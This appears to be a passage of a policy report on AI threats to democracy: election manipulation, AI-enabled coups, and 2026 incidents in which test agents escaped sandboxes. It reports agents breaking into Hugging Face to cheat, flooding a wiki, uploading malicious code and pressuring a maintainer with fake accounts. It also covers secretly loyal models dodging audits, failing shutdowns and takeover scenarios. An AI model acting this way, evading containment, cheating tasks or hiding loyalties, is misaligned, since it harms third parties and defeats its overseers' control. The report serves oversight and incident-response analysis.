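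Past evidence supports sceptics of the threat. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who had seen posts by Russian trolls on Twitter before the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and found that half were not deceptive. People could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. OpenAI says the operations it exposed in October 2026 closely resembled those from before AI.

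This is good evidence that past operations did little, but weaker evidence about future ones. The trolls of 2016 posted messages in a crowded feed, and the experiments suggest that conversation is considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested no models newer than May 2025. But a better chatbot still has to get voters to talk to it, and Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at MIT think it is too early to draw firm conclusions even about how biased or accurate existing chatbots are.

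A popular assistant could have much more influence than a covert operation, because people already trust it and ask it questions. The company that runs it, or a government pressuring that company, could slightly bias its answers to millions of people at once. Defences against fake accounts would not detect this. Outsiders would have to test the assistant's political answers regularly for bias, as the midterm studies tested for accuracy.

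### Powers that a government could turn on its critics

Officials who have the power to label speech as manipulation may use it against their opponents. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false, and ministers have used it against opposition politicians. In 2022, Turkey made spreading false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, and prosecutors have investigated journalists under that law.

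Annulling an election is the most extreme of these powers. Responding to the Romanian case in January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said that courts should cancel a result only in exceptional circumstances. It also said they should not rely solely on classified intelligence, since voters and candidates can't challenge evidence they haven't seen. Romania's court may have been right that the campaign broke the law, but the public evidence for cancelling millions of votes was thin.

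Some defences are easier to abuse than others. Ballot audits and classes on misinformation give nobody a way to silence critics. An agency like Viginum is more dangerous, although French law limits it to foreign operations and publicly available data, and it publishes its findings for others to check. Laws against false statements are the easiest to abuse and have the least evidence that they work in democracies. That is a good reason to start with paper ballots, accurate voting information and published investigations.

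### From manipulation to catastrophe

A manipulated election is a catastrophe only if the winner uses the office to make later elections meaningless, so that voters can no longer remove them. For this to happen, manipulation would have to swing a close election to someone who wants to stay in power for good, and the courts, officials and security forces would then have to fail to stop them.

The evidence for those steps is uneven. Experiments show that AI can change political opinions, but nobody has shown that AI manipulation has decided a national election. The last step doesn't require AI. Venezuela's elected government gradually took control of the courts and the election authority without it, then declared itself the winner in 2024, although tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that it had lost heavily.

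Manipulation could also do lasting damage without changing who wins an election, by making it easier for leaders to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The study collected its data before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may now offer less protection against false denials.

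A sudden deception could be worse than a slow one, because a forged order to troops or a fake report of a coup might start violence within hours, before any agency had traced it. But anyone who wanted to keep power afterwards would still need people or machines to carry out their orders.

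## Preventing the use of AI to seize power

Anyone who seizes power by force, or refuses to give it up, needs many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to guard the parliament, officials have to carry out the new orders, and most of the workforce has to keep going to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the work of all these people, so that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

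They mean AI systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. The best models are now very good at hacking, but no army has robots that could replace most of its soldiers.

### Why refusal matters

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, said the quick vote was possible because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots built to obey the president might have sealed the building before the lawmakers arrived.

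Human refusal often fails to stop coups, though. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies. Some needed very few participants, as long as the rest of the army didn't intervene. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

According to research reviewed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), whether a military unit goes along with a coup depends partly on who seems to be in control and whom it expects others to support. A plotter who controlled the AI that officers consult could tell every unit at once that the coup had already succeeded.

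Soldiers and police also restrain a government without refusing any particular order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that if a government does too much harm to the groups its security forces come from, those forces may let someone else overthrow it. A government with automated forces would face less of this risk.

Democracies now decline more often because elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power than because of military coups. AI could help leaders do this long before armies have robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could search every opponent's tax records for mistakes while ignoring the same mistakes by allies, or replace the staff of an electoral commission with software that carries out any order.

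### How a few people could gain control

The simplest way to use AI to seize power is to build AI that openly obeys one leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military systems to follow orders. But if developers train a combat robot to obey both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority, the robot may carry out an illegal order. Armies are more likely to overlook such a flaw if they are rushing to deploy robots before an enemy does.

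A hidden loyalty is harder to notice, because the system appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it while secretly working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives at leading AI companies. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to them. Each model could pass the loyalty on to its successor, until one designs software for the military. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use their company's next model to gain power without oversight.

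Exclusive access to the best AI could be enough to seize power even if the army has no robots. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company's AI could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people, if it is as efficient as the human brain. They also cite a forecast of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress. A company four months ahead could then have far better tools than the government for hacking, or for working out which generals might support a coup. Both figures are rough forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

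The argument could fail if armies keep people in charge of their weapons, or if competing developers stay close enough to one another to notice a plot. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

### Safeguards and ways around them

None of the proposed safeguards has been tested against a real attempt to seize power with AI. The evidence for them comes mostly from past coups and a few small experiments.

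| Safeguard | Who must adopt it | How a leader could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Developers and the armed forces | Issue an emergency decree that makes the order look legal |
| Shared control of military and government AI | Legislatures, ministries and the armed forces | Appoint loyalists to every post whose approval is needed |
| Published rules of behaviour | Developers and governments | Keep the rules for military versions secret |
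| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, or governments that require audits | Limit what auditors see, citing national security |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | Developers and the executive branch | Delay access or provide a weaker model |

Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgements to people. A system that refused unlawful orders would have to make those judgements itself. The judgement is easy if the order is to fire on the parliament, but much harder if two people both claim to be the lawful president and the system's only information comes from its operators. Plotters could feed it false news, or use another AI to search for a legal argument that it accepts. If 1,000 soldiers hear a bad argument, some will probably object, but 1,000 copies of the same model may all accept it. Still, AI that reliably followed the law could be a better safeguard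 than human soldiers, given how many coups soldiers have carried out.

Under shared control, no single person can command enough machines to take over. Suppose one official in 20 would join a plot. If sending military robots into the capital requires approval from three officials, the chance that all three would join is one in 8,000. But this assumes that the officials are independent, and a president who appoints all three can choose loyal ones. At least one approval should therefore come from someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge.

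Rulers have long split their armed forces into rival units for the same reason. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but that creating a new rival force can provoke one. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that dividing control of AI helps only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Buying military AI from several companies also limits the damage from a hidden loyalty in one company's systems, unless the companies all used the same company's AI to design them.

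When a developer publishes the rules its AI is meant to follow, outsiders can check them and complain if the AI breaks them. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and the Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues suggest showing the full rules to several independent bodies and publishing a redacted version.

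Researchers have begun to test audits for hidden loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports audits of models in three sizes that were trained to be secretly loyal. Auditors who could not look inside the models caught few of them, although they did better once they knew whom a model was meant to serve. Checks on the training data reliably found the examples that had taught the loyalty. In a similar study of another kind of hidden objective by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams that could inspect the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

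Auditors need the training data, which belongs to the company they are investigating. A company can also make tampering harder by dividing the training work among separate teams and storing a hash of the finished weights, so that any later change shows up. The test models were much simpler than the systems Davidson and colleagues fear. Nobody knows whether the same checks would find a loyalty that a highly capable AI had designed to be hard to detect.

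Equal access would let other branches of government use AI as good as the executive's. A legislature could use AI to work out why a ministry's software keeps selecting opposition donors for tax audits. Davidson and colleagues would make AI widely available for help with general strategy, but not for help with designing weapons. They would have several government bodies oversee that use instead.

They also advise against merging a country's AI developers into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might protect its model weights better and end the race between companies, but no outsider would have the expertise to check its work. Employees protected by whistleblower laws could still report a plot to seize power, but as AI replaces them, fewer people will be able to notice one.

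### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought over who may set limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

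On 24 February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

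Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also rejected the supply chain designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

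The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a 2018 law by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, whatever their motive. Anthropic had said it has no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

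Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling leaves the Pentagon's ban on Claude in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

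### Elected governments and their suppliers

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A Pentagon official also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call the company whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits, which would be a serious problem in combat. A government also has some reason to distrust its suppliers because company executives might gain hidden influence over an army, a fear Davidson and colleagues share. But Lin found no specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

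Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. For example, an agency might lawfully collect millions of records that each reveal little, then use AI to combine them into a profile of every citizen. A promise to stay within the law also offers less protection if the officials who want to do something get to decide whether it is lawful.

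These positions are more compatible than they sound. A government can choose its suppliers, and a company can decline to sell its product for some uses. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor, but she objected to the punishment. If a government can punish companies for refusing, few will insist on limits, including limits meant to prevent a coup.

Nothing in the court rulings suggests that the Pentagon wanted Claude for a seizure of power, but the dispute shows that contracts are a weak safeguard. Davidson and colleagues expected contract terms to last because a government can't change them on its own, but the Pentagon could drop Anthropic as a supplier instead. Having several suppliers makes this easier, although it also protects against hidden loyalties. The limits were also only promises, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't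 see how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Governments have to bind themselves

Many of these safeguards depend on the leaders they are meant to restrain. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. A law would be harder to change. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

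Kelly's provision would become law only if it stayed in the final bill. Even then, the person who authorises the force could be the one staging the coup. A rule requiring human approval therefore also needs to specify who must approve, and to require approval from more than one person.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but give two reasons for hope. Some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard might stop them. And as long as nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI, every leader has a reason to want limits on whoever does. That reason weakens once one side expects to win, so governments should adopt the limits early.

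The two-term limit on US presidents shows how a government can come to bind itself. George Washington chose not to seek a third term, and most of his successors followed his example. Franklin Roosevelt was the first to win a third term, in 1940, and he won a fourth in 1944. Congress and the states made the limit part of the Constitution in 1951. They exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, so he had less reason to oppose it. Congress could likewise pass limits on government AI that take effect after the next presidential election, since nobody yet knows which party they will bind. However, AI capable of helping with a coup could arrive before the limits take effect.

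## Responding when an AI system escapes control

An AI system can also escape its operators' control without anyone trying to seize power. This happened several times in 2026, mostly while companies were testing or training models. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into detecting an incident, verifying it, containing the system, permanently removing the threat and recovering. The framework is for disasters in which regaining control would be extremely costly. None of the 2026 incidents was that serious, but they tested the early steps, with mixed results.

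### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI deliberately loosened some safeguards to test its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one on hacking problems. The test was meant to be isolated from the internet, but Scientific American reports that an agent got online and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. One commentator told the magazine that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI asked, but cheated. That seems a fair description, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

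Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

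During an AISI test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, according to AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so telling a model to be careful can't replace a barrier that works.

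By mid-August, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Noticing and reporting

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff noticed an early escape and cleaned up the affected system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents escaped again two days later without anyone noticing, and that staff shut them down only after the break-in.

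Another case went unnoticed for much longer. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In Paubox's *OpenAI agent took over a small German wiki for three months*, a security executive says no monitoring caught the activity for three months.

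OpenAI noticed its next incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet and used a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

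That was too slow by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If that rule covered this alert, the run should have ended about 45 minutes after the escape.

Good monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Before August, OpenAI did not apply this monitoring to all training runs that used tools. A developer with less money may monitor only some of its work.

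The delays in disclosure varied as much as the delays in detection:

- OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within a day of learning about it, according to Paubox.
- It disclosed the September escape within six days.
- It acknowledged the wiki episode only after outsiders had published their findings.
- One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February. That test probably took place more than five months before Anthropic's first disclosure.

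State and EU reporting laws may not cover test incidents like these, and even California's 24-hour deadline would have expired more than 21 hours after the September run ended. Such reports can help a regulator learn from an incident, but they arrive too late to help stop one that lasts a few hours. To help stop an incident that short, the developer needs to warn the organisation under attack directly so that it can disconnect its systems.

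### Deciding who is in charge

Inside OpenAI, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. It is less clear who would take charge if an incident spread beyond one company.

| Step | Who can act | Power they have or lack |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Developers, cloud companies, outside researchers | Only the developer can see everything its hosted model does |
| Reporting | Developers | Legal duties exist in some places but may not cover tests |
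| Taking charge | US president, UK ministers, Chinese authorities | Broad emergency powers, mostly not written for AI |
| Stopping a hosted model | Developer | Can act at once; US officials have no dedicated power to order a halt |
| Cutting off computing | Cloud companies, governments | Contracts usually let a cloud company suspend a customer; governments can act only on their own territory |
| Restoring services | Affected organisations, cyber agencies | Agencies can mostly advise private companies, not order repairs |
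| Learning from the case | Developers, outside reviewers | No US agency investigates AI incidents as a matter of course, as one does for plane crashes |

UK ministers can make emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. A US president can close communications facilities under the Communications Act of 1934 after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Nobody has used either law against an AI system, and a court might not accept that a runaway model counts as a threat of war. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in June, but only by restricting foreigners' access to them. A similar order might not stop an American company from running a dangerous model internally.

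China has a more established chain of command. Its Emergency Response Law divides the management of every emergency into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues explain that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI and set four levels of severity.

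But the guidelines aren't binding, and Zhang and colleagues say much technical work remains. China, California, New York and the EU all lack a tested procedure for stopping an AI that has spread beyond its developer.

Chatham House wants governments to give their AI safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises, since these institutes mostly test models and give advice. It also wants governments to define in advance which events would trigger emergency powers, and to keep those powers under democratic control. These limits are important because governments have abused similar powers. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, for example, China cut off most of the region's internet for about ten months.

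### Stopping a model that the developer hosts

OpenAI has since built a more reliable way to stop its own models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. Each job needs permission to keep using the model, and the system refuses its next request once someone marks the job as stopped.

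The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because computers briefly store recent permissions, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI deploys the "Control Room" control system* (2026, in Chinese). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default. This should prevent a repeat of September's failure, when the run continued because the automatic shutdown didn't work.

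The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. If monitoring took 15 minutes to flag a problem and staff used their full 30 minutes to check it, the model would run for about 46 minutes before it stopped. Monitoring software can also pause a job directly, which is faster but will sometimes interrupt harmless work. In November, the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research but not yet all its other research, and OpenAI's public services used separate controls.

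A developer can also stop training. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. After the September escape, it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it explained that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". OpenAI's safeguards since then include running frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

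These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work when its safeguards fail. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and other companies may choose differently. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it thought pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

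US lawmakers have responded by calling for mandatory kill switches (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The September case suggests that any such law should require regular tests of the switch, since OpenAI's existing switch failed.

### Cutting off computers, networks and power

If the developer can't stop the system, others can try to cut off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 includes closing groups of data centres or sections of the network. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. All the responses to the 2026 incidents were Class 0.

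The right response also depends on whether the system is resisting. If several AI systems are accidentally driving one another out of control, an automatic circuit-breaker can separate them, just as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. If an AI is deliberately evading its operators, officials may have to escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they are sure it has worked. Gruetzemacher admits that he hasn't worked out how responders would tell these cases apart, so in the first minutes of an incident they may have to act without knowing which one they face.

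One proposal is to use a drastic measure only when an incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. But officials must also consider false alarms. Suppose shutting down a region's networks would cost $20 billion and prevent $200 billion of damage if the alarm is real. The shutdown is worthwhile if there is at least a 10% chance that the alarm is real. If hospitals and food suppliers have prepared well enough to reduce the cost to $5 billion, a 2.5% chance is enough. Such preparation therefore lets officials act earlier, when they are less certain.

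### Restoring services and learning from the incident

Reconnecting everything as soon as the system stops is dangerous because copies may remain on unchecked machines and could start running again. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends removing the threat before lifting restrictions, and restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" first. He also discusses using another AI to find surviving copies, but that AI might need nearly as much freedom as the escaped one.

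Even a small incident can require a lot of repair. Paubox reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Rebuilding requires clean backups and enough engineers, and an attack on hundreds of companies at once could leave too few engineers to repair them all.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that investigations after an incident look for causes without punishing individuals, so that staff are more willing to be honest. They also suggest regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. A developer investigating itself may still leave out embarrassing details. Outside investigators with access to the logs would be more credible, and could tell other developers which safeguards had failed.

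### Copies that nobody can recall

Control Room can stop a model only on computers that OpenAI controls. If someone downloads an open-weight model and loses control of it, the developer cannot shut it down, and the person running it may not notice or may not want to stop it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber ability, which suggests that models able to do what OpenAI's agents did in July could be free to download by early 2027.

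China faced a milder version of this problem in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhang and colleagues report that the national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. They could do this quickly because they had authority over those organisations, but they couldn't recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

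Copies running abroad are harder still to stop. Suppose a model is copying itself across 1,000 servers, 600 of them run by American companies, and the number of copies doubles every day. If the American companies shut down all 600, the remaining 400 copies would grow back to 1,000 in about 32 hours. Shutting down 900 would extend that to a little over three days. These numbers are made up, and no known incident has spread this way, but responders to one that did would need help from other countries within hours. Gruetzemacher thinks no single country could manage a widespread incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. The channel the United States and China agreed on in September could help with the first contact, but it does not oblige either side to shut anything down.

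### Whether any response could handle superintelligence

Responding to incidents works only if people can regain control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think this would probably be impossible against a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Biological weapons may be one example. A superintelligence might also invent threats, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people. Even if defence wins in the end, attackers may have an advantage for a while, and one catastrophe during that time could be irreversible.

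This argument is strong because defenders have to succeed every time. If they have an independent 95% chance of handling each of ten dangerous technologies, they have about a 60% chance of handling all ten. With 20 technologies, that falls to 36%.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the only acceptable course is to halt progress towards superintelligence before anyone trains a dangerous system. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

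A halt would also have to last a long time. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secret projects or countries outside the agreement could defeat the halt, but they consider the alternative more dangerous.

Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits it can't overcome. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission, and power stations could have manual shutdown switches that no software can override. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading someone to help it. He argues that this could make recovery possible, though very costly, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible.

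The two sides disagree most about how much a superintelligence could do. Gruetzemacher's examples depend on systems that are secure today remaining secure against it. Scher and colleagues expect it to find kinds of attack nobody has prepared for. Either could be right about a particular lock or switch, but defenders would need to protect every important route, and Gruetzemacher admits he doesn't know which organisation could manage such a large project. Many of the protections would also work only if they existed worldwide.

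They also depend on different assumptions about how fast AI will advance. Replacing the controls in power stations and robots would take years. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can automate AI research, it may produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. If that happens soon, most of the protections won't be ready, but slower progress would give governments more time to install them and to learn from smaller incidents.

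The 2026 incidents don't settle this disagreement. People stopped the systems involved, but those systems were far from superintelligent, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A more capable system might hide until it was too late to stop it.

The ability to respond is useful even if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, because less capable systems can still do serious damage. Countries enforcing a halt would also need to detect forbidden training runs and shut them down. Hospitals with backup power and cities with food reserves would be better prepared for an ordinary blackout.
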